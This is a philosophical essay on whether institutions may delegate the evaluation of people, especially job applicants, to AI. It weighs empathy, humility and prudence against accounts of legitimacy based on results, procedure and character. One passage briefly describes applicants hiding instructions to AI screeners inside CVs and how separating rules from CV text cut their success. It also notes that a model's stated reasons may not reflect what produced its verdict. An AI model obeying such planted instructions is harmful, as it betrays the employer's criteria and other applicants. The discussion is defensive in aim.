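# Can the authority to evaluate people be delegated to AI? Empathy, humility and prudence in human and machine evaluators

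## What it means to hand evaluation to a machine

Schools grade people, banks rate them and employers choose among them, and in each case someone acts on the result. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, scoring, ranking and rejecting people, most visibly in hiring. Much of the debate about these systems concerns accuracy and bias. A separate question is whether an institution can justifiably give a machine the power to evaluate people, even if the machine does it well.

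One objection to giving AI the authority to evaluate people is that legitimate evaluation requires empathy, humility and prudence, which machines lack. Empathy means working out what the other person thinks, feels and faces, and perhaps feeling some of it too. Humility means attending to one's limits as an evaluator and acting accordingly. Prudence is practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, the ability to see what a particular case calls for when rules do not settle it. Many people who run hiring hold similar views. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM asked human resources staff what work AI should stay out of. One answer included final candidate evaluations among the tasks that need "deep human empathy, nuanced judgment, and genuine interpersonal connection".

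### One applicant, three assessors

Suppose a hospital wants someone to plan its equipment maintenance. The advertisement asks for an engineering diploma "or equivalent" and work in the field within the past year. Ruth applies. She learned her trade on cargo ship engines. She has a marine certificate but no diploma, and the last two years of her CV are blank.

Three assessors might handle her application:

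- A recruiter who is kind but erratic. He reads her letter twice, wonders about the gap and phones her to ask. On another afternoon, with sixty applications still to go, he rejects someone with nearly the same history in under a minute.
- A model that is accurate but indifferent. Its scores match who turns out to do the job well more closely than the recruiter's opinions do. Nothing about Ruth matters to it.
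- The behavioural twin of a virtuous recruiter. This is an imagined machine that gives the same verdicts and reasons as a recruiter with all three virtues. It asks about the gap, flags what it cannot tell from a marine certificate, and recommends an exception whenever the good recruiter would. It has none of the inner life.

These are stipulations, and how accurate real recruiters and models are is an empirical question. The case separates caring, accuracy and caring behavior, which we usually expect to find together. The recruiter cares about Ruth but may well misjudge her, the model probably judges her correctly without caring, and the twin does everything a caring person would do.

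### How a language model screens a CV

AI screening involves several steps before the last one, which roughly fits the popular picture of a chatbot that reads a CV and gives its opinion. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, September 2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes the whole chain. The software turns the employer's request into a structured list of requirements. It searches a database for a pool of candidates up to some maximum size, removes those who fail explicit filters, and ranks the rest into a shortlist. It then gathers evidence on each criterion for the shortlisted people only, forms a judgement, and recommends or takes an action. An error early in the chain limits everything after it, because even a perfect ranking cannot include a candidate the search never found. If the search looks for the words "engineering diploma", it may exclude Ruth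 before anything has evaluated her.

The language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, usually comes in towards the end of the process. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four such models as CV screeners. Its design shows how the surrounding software builds a prompt from the job requirements, the rules for who goes forward, a note of what the current user may change, the text of the CV, and an instruction about the form of the answer. The answer might be a yes or no, a grade, a number, a checklist of criteria, a choice between two candidates or a ranking of several. The model generates it piece by piece, the software records it, and a person or an automatic rule acts on it.

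The employer's rules and the applicant's CV both reach the model as text, so an applicant can hide an instruction to the screener inside the CV. In tests by Roy and colleagues, clearly separating the rules from the CV text and setting explicit permissions cut the success rate of such instructions from about 96% to below 6%. The model also generates its verdict and its reasons in the same way, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. Unless the employer has checked the model's scores against how people later did in the job, a score of 62 out of 100 is closer to a comment like "fairly good" than to a measurement.

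In SHRM's survey of December 2025, 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. SHRM is a professional body rather than a vendor, which makes the figure more credible, but its panel is unweighted. The figure also includes tasks like scheduling interviews, so AI screening is presumably rarer. Liu, Eaton and colleagues' *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (2026) found that AI use among New Jersey employers "remains modest", and CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies in Britain as fairly limited. But the share of employers using AI probably understates the share of applicants who encounter it, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. In SHRM's sample, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100.

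### Measuring, predicting, evaluating, deciding

Ruth's CV shows 24 months without a job, which is a measurement. A statistical model built on past employees might give her a 70% chance of still being in the post after a year, which is a prediction. "She is suitable for this job" is an evaluation, a judgment of how good or suitable someone is by some standard. Whether to invite her to an interview is a decision. The hospital could decide by drawing lots, without evaluating her at all, or it could judge her suitable and still not invite her because it has run out of interview slots.

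RadicalxChange's *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* distinguishes questions that a mechanical test can settle, such as how many marbles are in a jar, from questions that no such test can settle, such as whether a film is great. People tend to handle the second kind in one of two ways. They substitute a testable question, which subtly changes what is being asked, or they defer to an authority, "not necessarily because it is always correct" but because they accept its right to decide. Hiring involves both. An employer can let the testable question "Will she stay a year?" stand in for "Is she suitable?" without anyone having argued that the two are the same. Even if a model answers the testable question very well, the hospital still has to decide what it should want in a maintenance planner.

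Measurement can also hide an evaluation. Zhao and Wei want a system to mark each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown, and to treat missing information as unknown. Ruth's two blank years are missing information, so software that subtracts points for them is evaluating her, although it appears only to count months.

Evaluating and acting can be separated in practice as well. In 2023 Liu, Eaton and colleagues, in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, surveyed 233 organisations. Among those with at least one AI hiring tool, 60% never used AI to analyse and evaluate applications, but only 32% never used it to enact decisions, a stage that includes telling applicants the outcome. These figures are old by now, but they suggest that a machine can deliver a rejection that people decided on.

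### The parts of evaluative authority

Evaluative authority is the recognised power to give verdicts on people that others then act on. It has several parts, and one person need not hold them all:

- Setting the criteria. Somebody at the hospital decided that the job needs a diploma.
- Interpreting the evidence. Does a marine certificate count as "equivalent"?
- Giving the verdict, that is, suitable or not.
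- Granting exceptions. Ruth has not worked in the past year, so on the rules as written she is out unless someone waives that requirement.
- Answering for the result: explaining it to Ruth, putting it right if it was wrong, and taking the blame.

Roy and colleagues emphasise the difference between interpreting a requirement and granting an exception to it. Recognising that an unusual history satisfies a requirement is part of the evaluator's task, but waiving the requirement takes authority that an organisation may reserve for someone more senior. A request to "ignore the missing qualification and shortlist her" is a legitimate exception when an authorised administrator makes it, but an attack on the system when an ordinary recruiter does.

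The line between applying a criterion and setting one is thin. Whoever decides what "equivalent" means for four hundred applicants has more or less rewritten the criterion. Employers want language models because they can handle varied and messy evidence, but that flexibility gives the models some power over the criteria, whether or not anyone intended it. Accountability for the result seems the hardest part to transfer, because a model can generate an explanation for Ruth but can't lose its job or pay damages.

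### Delegation and its neighbours

Delegating means giving another agent a task and the authority to decide it. A recruiter who searches a CV for the word "diploma" is using a tool and makes every decision himself. If he reads a model's score and reasons and then decides for himself, he is taking advice. The hospital delegates once it lets the score determine who gets an interview. Roy and colleagues describe delegation as assigning a task along with responsibilities and limits on authority, and those limits distinguish it from abdication. An employer abdicates when it switches on a screening product, never checks what the product does, and refers Ruth to the vendor when she complains.

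Official descriptions are a poor guide to which of these is happening. If the model ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, the model alone has evaluated the other 370 people, even if the hospital's policy calls it an adviser.

Zhao and Wei grade recruitment systems by how much they do on their own, in five levels:

- A0: the system transforms text, for example by pulling dates and job titles out of Ruth's CV.
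- A1: it makes predictions or recommendations over a fixed set of records, such as a ranked list of applicants.
- A2: it supports a decision through several stages, sets out evidence for each criterion, and passes the case to a person.
- A3: it keeps track of the case and chooses its own next step. It can look up what a marine certificate covers, ask for more information or defer, but it cannot start any consequential action in the outside world.
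- A4: it can act under explicit authority, by writing to Ruth or changing her status in another system.

They record permissions on a separate scale (observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, execute it), and they record authority over the employment decision separately as well. This is because a system can conduct interviews by itself while a person still decides whom to hire. Conversely, an A1 ranking tool is technically modest, but if the hospital adds a rule that rejects everyone who scores below 60, the tool makes the final decision on most applicants. The level of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to who or what has authority over the decision.

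None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded establishes that a system can safely make final employment decisions. They chose those works to represent the field, not as a full count of it, so this is a gap in the evidence and far from proof that such systems fail.

### Weizenbaum and Smith

The classic case against handing over such tasks comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot whose users sometimes took it to be intelligent. Weizenbaum held that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, Front Porch Republic, 2025). He makes the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), and Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) reproduces the central passage. Weizenbaum concedes there that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric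 judgements, and may even get some of them right, so better accuracy would not have changed his mind.

The passage gives two reasons, which have different implications for future machines. The first is that a computer would reach its decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", which no improvement in the machine could change. The second is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, and so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows for the possibility that computers could become wise. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) rules this out in its summary of the book, saying that computers will always lack qualities such as compassion and wisdom. The summary also reports Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding, a computation that a programmer can in principle write down, and choosing, which is a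 product of judgement and includes things like emotion that calculation leaves out.

Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguishes reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By reckoning, he means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and fitted to the situation at hand. To judge, a system would have to be directed at the world itself, not just its own representations, distinguish the actual from the merely possible, and care about the difference because something is at stake. A judge who read "marine engineering certificate" would want to know whether this woman could keep the ventilators running, whereas a reckoning system would only process the string.

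Smith did not see how the methods of the time could lead to judgement, but did not claim that only humans could ever judge. AI systems have become far more capable since 2019, but that alone does not answer Smith, whose complaint was about commitment rather than skill. A better reply is that the standard is so demanding that people regularly miss it, as Smith admitted. The recruiter on his bad afternoon is hardly engaged with the world in the way it requires. Another is that Smith gives no test for telling which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning, which an employer would have to know.

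Weizenbaum's concepts of compassion and wisdom are close to empathy and prudence. Humility is closest to Smith's idea that a judge defers to the world rather than to its own picture of it.

### The virtue argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. An evaluation of a person is legitimate only if whoever gives it has empathy, humility and prudence.
2. AI systems lack at least one of these virtues.
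3. An institution may delegate evaluative authority only to an agent that can give legitimate evaluations.
4. Therefore no institution may delegate evaluative authority over people to an AI system.

An evaluator is "legitimate" if it is justified in exercising its authority, whether or not people believe it is (philosophers disagree about what the justification consists in). The conclusion follows only if "has empathy" means the same thing throughout, and the argument is most likely to fail on this point. A good evaluator quite plausibly must take the applicant's situation into account the way an empathetic person would, and current machines quite plausibly feel nothing. But someone who uses the first claim to support premise 1 and the second to support premise 2 is using "has empathy" in two different senses. The case of the behavioural twin is meant to reveal this error, since the twin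 does everything an empathetic evaluator would do and feels nothing.

Because premise 1 makes all three virtues necessary, a critic of AI has to show only that machines lack one of them. But the critic must then defend the necessity of that particular virtue, without relying on the other two.

On a strong reading, the conclusion bars machines from reaching any verdict on a person, however good the machines get. That would rule out software that passes or fails people on a multiple-choice driving theory test, which few people find objectionable. A weak reading bars only certain verdicts, presumably those where the stated criteria leave the case open and the result matters a lot. Ruth's case looks like one of them. The weak reading is much more plausible, but anyone who holds it needs to say which verdicts it bars, and the test that Smith leaves out is also absent here.

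The premise that AI lacks the virtues would fail if having a virtue were just a matter of reliable conduct and some system met that standard, or if there were good evidence that machines have an inner life. A model's warm rejection letters would not be enough to show either. The premise about delegation would fail if an institution could be legitimate as a whole while one part of it lacked the virtues. Perhaps the hospital could let a model give first verdicts so long as people with the right character set the criteria, hear requests for exceptions and answer to Ruth for the outcome. Whether that works depends on how cleanly the parts of evaluative authority can be separated, and at least two of them, interpretation and criteria, cannot be separated very cleanly.

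A clear example of a legitimate evaluator without the virtues would refute the claim that legitimate evaluation needs them. The accurate but indifferent model is a better test of that claim than the erratic recruiter, though people sometimes use someone like him as a counterexample. He shows at most that kindness is not enough, and the premise is only that the virtues are necessary. (He does raise a different problem for the argument, because if he lacks humility and prudence, premise 1 disqualifies him along with the machine.) Suppose the model turns Ruth down, correctly, by a fair standard that the hospital had published in advance. If she has no complaint beyond her disappointment, the premise is false for hiring, so its defenders have to say what her complaint would be.

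## What makes an evaluation of a person legitimate

Suppose the accurate but indifferent model is correct to turn Ruth down. Whether she still has a complaint depends on what gives an evaluator the right to evaluate. That right might come from good results, a fair procedure, or the evaluator's character. Philosophers developed all three accounts mainly for governments and courts, so they need some adjusting to fit hiring at a hospital. Only the account based on character directly supports the premise that a legitimate evaluator must have empathy, humility and prudence. On the other two, these virtues matter only insofar as they improve the results or the procedure.

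### Authority from results

Joseph Raz's "service conception" is the best-known account that justifies authority by its results. The idea is that an authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already had reason to do. It consists of three theses from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, quotes and explains:

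- The normal justification thesis is the test. The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other "is likely better to comply with the reasons which apply to him" by accepting the authority's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. (The directives themselves do not count among the reasons.)
- According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances.
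- According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive is not one more reason to weigh with the rest. It "should exclude and take the place of some of them".

A patient who knows no medicine is more likely to take the right drug if he follows his doctor's orders than if he chooses for himself, so the doctor has authority over him about drugs. She may have no such authority over a patient who knows more medicine than she does. The test compares how a particular subject does with and without the authority.

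In hiring, the natural subject of the evaluator's authority is the hospital, which has reasons to want a planner who will keep the ventilators running. If the hospital would choose better by treating the model's ranking as final than by letting the recruiter work through the applications, the model passes the test. The pre-emption thesis also helps explain how delegating to the model differs from taking its advice. If the model has already marked Ruth down for her two blank years, a recruiter who adds its score to his own impression, which also includes those years, counts them twice.

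On this account, neither the recruiter's kindness nor the model's lack of it affects whether their authority is legitimate. But accuracy isn't enough for legitimacy, because Raz also held that the people under an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. A hospital that has never compared the model's scores with how people later did in the job cannot form such beliefs, even if the scores happen to be accurate.

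Accuracy may also justify less than it seems to. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagined a financial expert whose instructions about his pension he would do well simply to follow, and pointed out that she still has no right to his obedience. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) reconstructs Raz's reply. Raz agreed that the expert has no authority over Darwall, but denied that the case meets his test for legitimate authority. Once she has named a fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as well as she does where to put his money. She has a claim to his belief but not to his obedience, because he gains nothing further by treating her word as binding.

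An accurate model closely resembles the financial expert. Its ranking gives the hospital a reason to believe something but does not bind it. Raz's reply leaves room for real authority in two kinds of case, when people need to coordinate and when someone has to make a vague boundary precise. Hiring has such a boundary, since someone must decide what "or equivalent" covers and decide it the same way for all four hundred applicants. The service conception therefore supports binding authority most strongly in matters of interpretation, even though that is where it is hardest to check whether the model is right.

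None of this settles what the hospital owes Ruth. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, described the problem as one of justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". Ruth does not subject her will to anyone's, because a rejection doesn't require her to do anything and it is the hospital that acts on the ranking. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, distinguishes a state's authority from its legitimacy. A state has authority if its commands can create duties, and it is legitimate if it may issue and enforce those commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". Ruth's question is closer to one about legitimacy, because she wants to know whether the hospital may treat her this way.

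Raz's test can take account of Ruth only indirectly. If the hospital already has a duty to consider applicants fairly, that duty is one of the reasons that apply to the hospital, so by the dependence thesis the verdict should reflect it. But Raz's account of authority doesn't establish that duty, and it doesn't settle whether Ruth may ask for an explanation.

### Authority from procedure

Hershovitz observes that we judge some authorities only by what they tell us to do. It makes no difference to a patient whether her doctor read all the literature or phoned a colleague, as long as the treatment is the best available. But we object when government officials decide in secret, even if they decide well. To the hospital, a recruiter is like the doctor, but to Ruth he is more like the government, because she did not choose him and he is not working for her.

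In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) gives a procedural account of legitimacy written with AI in mind. Lazar argues that anyone who has power over others must answer three questions: what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right. Pointing to good results answers only the "what" question. To answer "how", the powerful must stay within a limited sphere, follow clear rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, show the evidence and reasons behind an adverse decision, and be genuinely open to challenge. To answer "who", they need authorisation from the community they govern.

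Lazar then argues that all of this requires publicity. If a state always used its power for good ends, but its citizens had no way to find out whether it followed its own rules or who authorised it, they could not hold anyone to account or know what they had authorised. So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check them. The explanation should cover which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. It need not cover every parameter of a model.

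Lazar argues that when someone uses power for good reasons but without following the proper procedure, the person affected may feel wronged but often has no valid complaint. Everyone else does have one, because the community has a right to decide who exercises power and how. So if the model rejects Ruth correctly but nobody can explain how it reached that decision, the main complaint might belong to the public.

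It is unclear how far Lazar's standards apply to hiring. They apply most strongly where the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, that is, to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. A vendor whose software screens applicants for thousands of employers comes much closer to governing than a hospital filling one post, which barely governs anybody. Lazar similarly argues that the maker of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, could alter bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

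Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from the individual instead. It grounds the right in what it calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of three abilities: to have a say in the rules, to plan one's conduct to meet them, and to get mistakes put right. People need these abilities most in hierarchies they cannot realistically avoid.

One of Vredenburgh's cases is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. Each application included a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that people need a right to an explanation even though Behm's family could act on the evidence they had, because most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns only that she was rejected because of a personality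 score or a credit score cannot tell whether that was objectionable. She also needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

What Vredenburgh asks for is fairly modest: a high-level description of the rule, the main reasons for it, and some information about what people generally have to do to meet it. The hospital might tell Ruth that it accepts marine certificates only if they cover electrical systems, explain why, and name a course that would fill the gap. Vredenburgh is explicit, though, that the Behm case does not establish a duty to explain most decisions in the labour market, and takes no position on exactly how far the duty extends there. (What the law requires is yet another matter.)

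Neither account requires anything of the evaluator's inner life. In Vredenburgh's view, people can usually hold an institution to account without knowing the motives behind a particular decision. Lazar gives a similar answer to the objection that human minds are opaque too. An organisation doesn't need to analyse anyone's motives to show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who was authorised to decide. If that is right, premise 1 of the virtue argument is false on the procedural account, because an evaluator without character is legitimate if it satisfies the procedure.

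It is less clear whether a language model can satisfy this requirement. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people have reason to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. High-level rules are easier to supply, but they explain Ruth's rejection only if the model follows them. The hospital would have to test this, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in an irrelevant detail and comparing the scores.

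Accuracy can matter more than an explanation, as when a patient prefers a drug that works, for reasons nobody knows, to a worse drug that everybody understands. In Lazar's view, patients can accept this because medicine has clinical trials, doctors they have good reason to trust, and interests that patient and doctor share. Hiring offers weaker grounds for trust, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done, and its interests differ from theirs whenever a quick rejection is cheaper than a careful one.

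### Authority from character

The legal philosopher Lawrence Solum, who wrote about judges, gives the fullest account based on character. He starts by arguing that no theory of judging would defend stupidity, foolishness, corruption, cowardice or a hot temper in a judge, so everyone should want judges to have at least the opposite virtues. This much is uncontroversial, because even people who think good character matters only for its effects can accept it.

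Solum goes further by reversing the order of explanation. Most theories first say what makes a decision correct and then ask which traits help a judge reach it. Solum first describes the virtuous judge and defines good decisions by reference to that judge. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Virtue Jurisprudence* (2004) sets this out in five definitions:

- A judicial virtue is a disposition of mind or will, possible for human beings, that together with the other judicial virtues reliably leads its possessor to just decisions.
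- A virtuous judge is one who has these virtues.
- A virtuous decision is one that a virtuous judge makes by acting from the virtues.
- A lawful decision is one that a virtuous judge would characteristically make in the circumstances.
- A just decision is the same thing as a virtuous decision.

*Virtue Jurisprudence* (Solum, 2003) names temperance, courage, good temper, intelligence, wisdom (meaning prudence) and justice as virtues of a judge, and leaves the list open. The list does not include empathy or humility, but the paper analyses impartiality as "even-handed sympathy for those affected by adjudication", which is close to empathy.

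A decision is lawful if it matches what a virtuous judge would do, whoever makes it. It is just only if a virtuous judge makes it, acting from virtue. This distinction matters for machines because, if the behavioural twin has no virtues, none of its verdicts could be just, even if they were all lawful in this sense.

Even so, Solum's theory does not establish premise 1. On this view, judges who lack the virtues should aim at lawful decisions and try to become better people. The five definitions do not remove them from the bench or make their rulings void. By analogy, an evaluator without character might be entitled to give an evaluation even if it falls short of full justice. A defender of the virtue argument must still show that an evaluation that is less than just is therefore illegitimate, which is the controversial step.

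It is also doubtful that a ruling is right because a virtuous judge would make it. A judge who has to defend a ruling cites the statute, the evidence and earlier cases. Telling the losing side that a virtuous judge would have decided the same way would not explain why they lost. This suggests that virtue helps a judge find the right answer, but something else makes it right. Solum's view is more plausible where there is little to cite. Two excellent judges can disagree about a hard case without either breaking the law, and sometimes a good judge departs from a rule because the case has features that nobody considered when writing it. Ruth's marine certificate is a small case of this sort.

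### Three roles for a virtue

"Legitimate evaluation needs empathy" could be a claim about any of three roles, and the argument against machines differs in each.

Empathy might be a means to accurate verdicts. The recruiter phones Ruth about the gap in her CV because he wonders what happened to her, and he learns something relevant. But any other way of getting the same information would work equally well, such as a question about career breaks on the hospital's application form. Similarly, a checklist can partly replace prudence, and a second marker can partly replace humility. If the virtues matter only as means to accurate verdicts, whether machines can do without them is an empirical question about how well particular substitutes work.

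A virtue might instead be part of what a proper verdict is, as in Solum's definition of a just decision. A substitute for the virtue then fails by definition, just as a perfect copy of a signature is not a signature. We would still need to show that evaluations of people are like signatures in this respect, and we can't do that merely by defining "just" to include the virtue.

Or the virtue might matter as something the evaluator expresses to the person judged. An example from Hershovitz, modelled on one of Raz's, illustrates this. Aaron has a reason to visit his grandmother in hospital, but he goes only because he hopes to run into Michelle, whom he has a crush on. He does what the reason requires, but not for that reason, so he doesn't show his grandmother the respect that a visit is supposed to show. Perhaps an evaluator who gives Ruth the right verdict without taking any interest in her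 likewise fails to show her respect.

Raz thought that such cases were special, and that for most reasons it is enough to do what they require. That seems right for most paperwork, such as a passport renewal, where nobody minds what the clerk is thinking. Job applications fall somewhere between that and the grandmother's case. An applicant has told strangers about her life and asked for their opinion of it, which calls for some consideration, but most applicants want the job much more than the recruiter's regard. It is also unclear who has to express respect. The hospital can show Ruth respect through the time it allows, the questions it asks and the letter it sends, even if no individual evaluator feels anything. This leaves open whether she has received the kind of respect that people owe each other simply as persons, and whether a machine has the standing to judge her at all.

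### Evaluators without character

Institutions already make decisions about people in which the decision-maker's character has little or no influence. If premise 1 is true, at least some of these decisions should look illegitimate.

When a university hides the names on exam scripts, even a very empathetic examiner cannot work out what a candidate was going through on the day. Hershovitz illustrates a reason to disregard other reasons with a baseball commissioner who loves one team and must not act on that in office. Anonymity achieves the same for examiners without relying on their self-control. If the candidate was ill, a separate committee can consider that without changing the mark. The examiner still needs some prudence to mark an essay, and some feel for what the candidate meant by a clumsy sentence. But the procedure excludes empathy for the candidate's situation, and most students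 would regard it as fairer for that reason.

Suppose a country's immigration rule admits anyone who scores 70 points for age, language, qualifications and salary. The rule expresses an evaluation of who would be a suitable immigrant, but the official or spreadsheet that adds up the points contributes no judgement. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) traces the defence of this kind of administration to the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal civil servant carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". The absence of personal character is a source of legitimacy here, because impersonal procedure lets the public see that officials are doing what the elected legislature decided.

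Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of that defence. An automated system sent thousands of people notices that they owed money to the welfare agency. According to Vredenburgh, it estimated each person's fortnightly income by averaging their income over the whole year, so someone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have earned too much while on benefits. For Lazar, the scandal was that the system applied a rule it should not have applied, and he does not mention anybody's character in explaining it. A virtue theorist would reply that a humane official looking at a single casual worker's payslips would have seen the problem. I think it's plausible that both are right, but then the official's virtue is a means of detecting errors, and a trial run on a few hundred real payslips could also have detected this one.

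A lottery among qualified applicants removes judgement from the final choice. If thirty people could all do the maintenance job well, the hospital might draw a name. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks, because somebody had already evaluated the applicants to decide who was qualified. But the lottery does show that a person can legitimately miss out on a job through a process that takes nothing about her into account. It also shows that accuracy is not always what justifies a choice, since a random draw doesn't measure anything.

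Randomness alone is not enough either. Lazar imagines a town that picks a hundred litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. When one of them orders you to pick up rubbish, she cannot show that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. The hospital's losing candidates would have a similar complaint if they could not confirm that a draw took place.

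The vicious judge who rules correctly is the hardest of the four cases, and it helps to separate two versions of it. In the first, the judge takes a bribe from the party who deserved to win anyway. Almost everyone would want that ruling set aside, and the procedural account explains why at least as well as the virtue account does. The judge would have ruled the other way if the other side had paid more, so the ruling was correct by accident, and Lazar argues that one purpose of a fair procedure is to protect against accidentally correct decisions.

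The other judge takes no bribes and follows the law scrupulously, but despises the defendant. He keeps his contempt to himself, and would have reached the same verdict about anyone with the same evidence against them. In Solum's terms the ruling is lawful but not just. Yet it is hard to say what an appeal court should do about it. The defendant could complain of an insult if the contempt had shown, or of bias if it had affected his reading of the evidence, but neither happened. His contempt is grounds for criticizing him and a good reason not to promote him, but not a reason to think he had no right to give the verdict.

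### Moving the virtue to the designer

Defenders of the virtue argument could consistently condemn anonymous marking and points systems along with AI, but this would make the argument much less attractive, since people often adopt such procedures because they distrust the discretion of individual evaluators. A more promising reply is that the designers of the procedure exercise the virtue. The people who introduced anonymous marking showed humility about evaluators by recognising that examiners have favourites, and good drafters of a points rule think about what applicants' lives are like. Schmitz and Bryson offer some support for looking at designers. They argue that when responsibility disappears into an automated system, it does so because of choices people made about the technology and the institution, and they want clear lines of human accountability.

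The first problem with this reply is that we do not usually check the character of the people who design procedures. A fair exam devised by a vain and callous professor is still fair, and nobody would annul the results on learning what the professor was like. Good character makes good procedures more likely, so it matters as a means here too, but people judge a procedure by its content and by whether they can challenge it.

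The other problem is that the same reply can be used to defend AI evaluators. If virtuous designers can make a spreadsheet's verdicts legitimate, virtuous people at the hospital could presumably do the same for an AI model's. Premise 1 would then be about institutions, and it would no longer follow that no institution may delegate to AI.

A defender can still distinguish a spreadsheet from a language model. Whoever writes a points rule can work out how it will treat any applicant, so their care, or lack of it, affects every case. But nobody at the hospital has decided in advance how the model should treat a certificate in ship engines. If the model settles that, the designers' virtues do not obviously extend to the decision, because they never considered the case. Schmitz and Bryson raise a related worry about public offices. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that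 a bureaucracy stays stable partly because its officials have different moral dispositions, correct each other, and sometimes question their instructions or blow the whistle. Replacing many officials with a single system could remove that source of stability, however conscientious the system's designers were. Strictly, though, this is an argument for having a variety of evaluators, and it would count almost as heavily against a hundred virtuous officials with identical dispositions.

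So premise 1 is false if it covers every evaluation of a person, and requiring the virtue of the designer instead of the evaluator doesn't produce a true version that excludes AI. These cases don't refute the weak reading, and they suggest two grounds for it. Whoever decides a case that the criteria leave open may need something like the virtues to get the answer right, or the person judged may be entitled to that kind of consideration.

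## Empathy in the evaluator

Most people would describe the recruiter's phone call to Ruth as empathetic. Empathy covers several things, though, and a person or machine can have some of them without the others. An evaluator may not need them all.

### Three kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks, feels and faces. Affective empathy means sharing some of her feelings. Compassionate concern, which psychologists often call motivational empathy, means wanting things to go well for her, for her own sake.

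Someone can have any of these without the others. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whose book *Against Empathy* argues against affective empathy, observes that good people share cognitive empathy with "successful con men, seducers, and torturers" (quoted in Persson and Savulescu, *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, 2017). An interviewer can use cognitive empathy to pick the question that will rattle a nervous candidate. Conversely, the recruiter could wish Ruth well and still misread why her CV is blank.

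Sympathy means feeling bad for someone, which does not require sharing her feelings or even understanding them. The recruiter might feel sorry for Ruth because he assumes she was ill, when she was actually travelling.

People often take empathy to imply leniency, which means holding someone to a lower standard than the stated one. After Barack Obama nominated Sonia Sotomayor to the US Supreme Court in 2009, critics seized on a speech in which she had hoped that a Latina woman's experience would often lead her to better conclusions. According to *An Epistemic Case* (2014), some took this as a sign that she would favour people she identified with. But understanding an applicant can also count against her. If Ruth's letter makes clear that what she loved about ships was having an engine in pieces in front of her, a perceptive recruiter may realise that she would hate scheduling other people's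 repairs.

### What a gap in a CV means

Ruth's blank years could mean illness, prison, a failed business or a long run of rejections, and these have very different implications for the job. The evaluator also has to interpret her silence about them, since people with nothing to hide sometimes leave a gap because they expect any explanation to sound like an excuse.

Suppose that when the recruiter phones, Ruth tells him she came ashore to nurse her father and, while there, kept the boilers and the lift running in his block of flats. The hospital presumably asks for recent work because skills go out of date, so this work matters a lot. She left it off her CV because it was unpaid and she didn't think it counted. A recruiter with no idea how someone in her position writes a CV would not have known to ask about it. This is an argument for cognitive empathy as a means to an accurate verdict.

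Affective empathy might help a recruiter by changing what he notices. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, describe this effect in medicine. Patients often start with a hint, such as remarking anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if they sense that the doctor has registered its importance. Similarly, a recruiter who feels a little of Ruth's unease when she says she "took some time out" may pause at the right moment.

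He may also notice that this rejection, one of several hundred for him, could end her attempt to get back into work. That does not make her any more suitable, but it is a reason to take more care over the decision.

When an evaluator would lose nothing by rejecting an applicant quickly, the ordinary incentives all favour doing so. An evaluator who wants things to go well for the applicant still has a reason to spend another ten minutes on her application. I think this is the best argument that an evaluator needs more than skill.

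Adding a question about career breaks to the application form and having a second person review one in twenty rejections would replace much of what feeling and concern contribute. These measures are a worse substitute for cognitive empathy, because someone still has to read Ruth's answer about the boilers and understand why it matters.

### Bloom and Prinz against empathy

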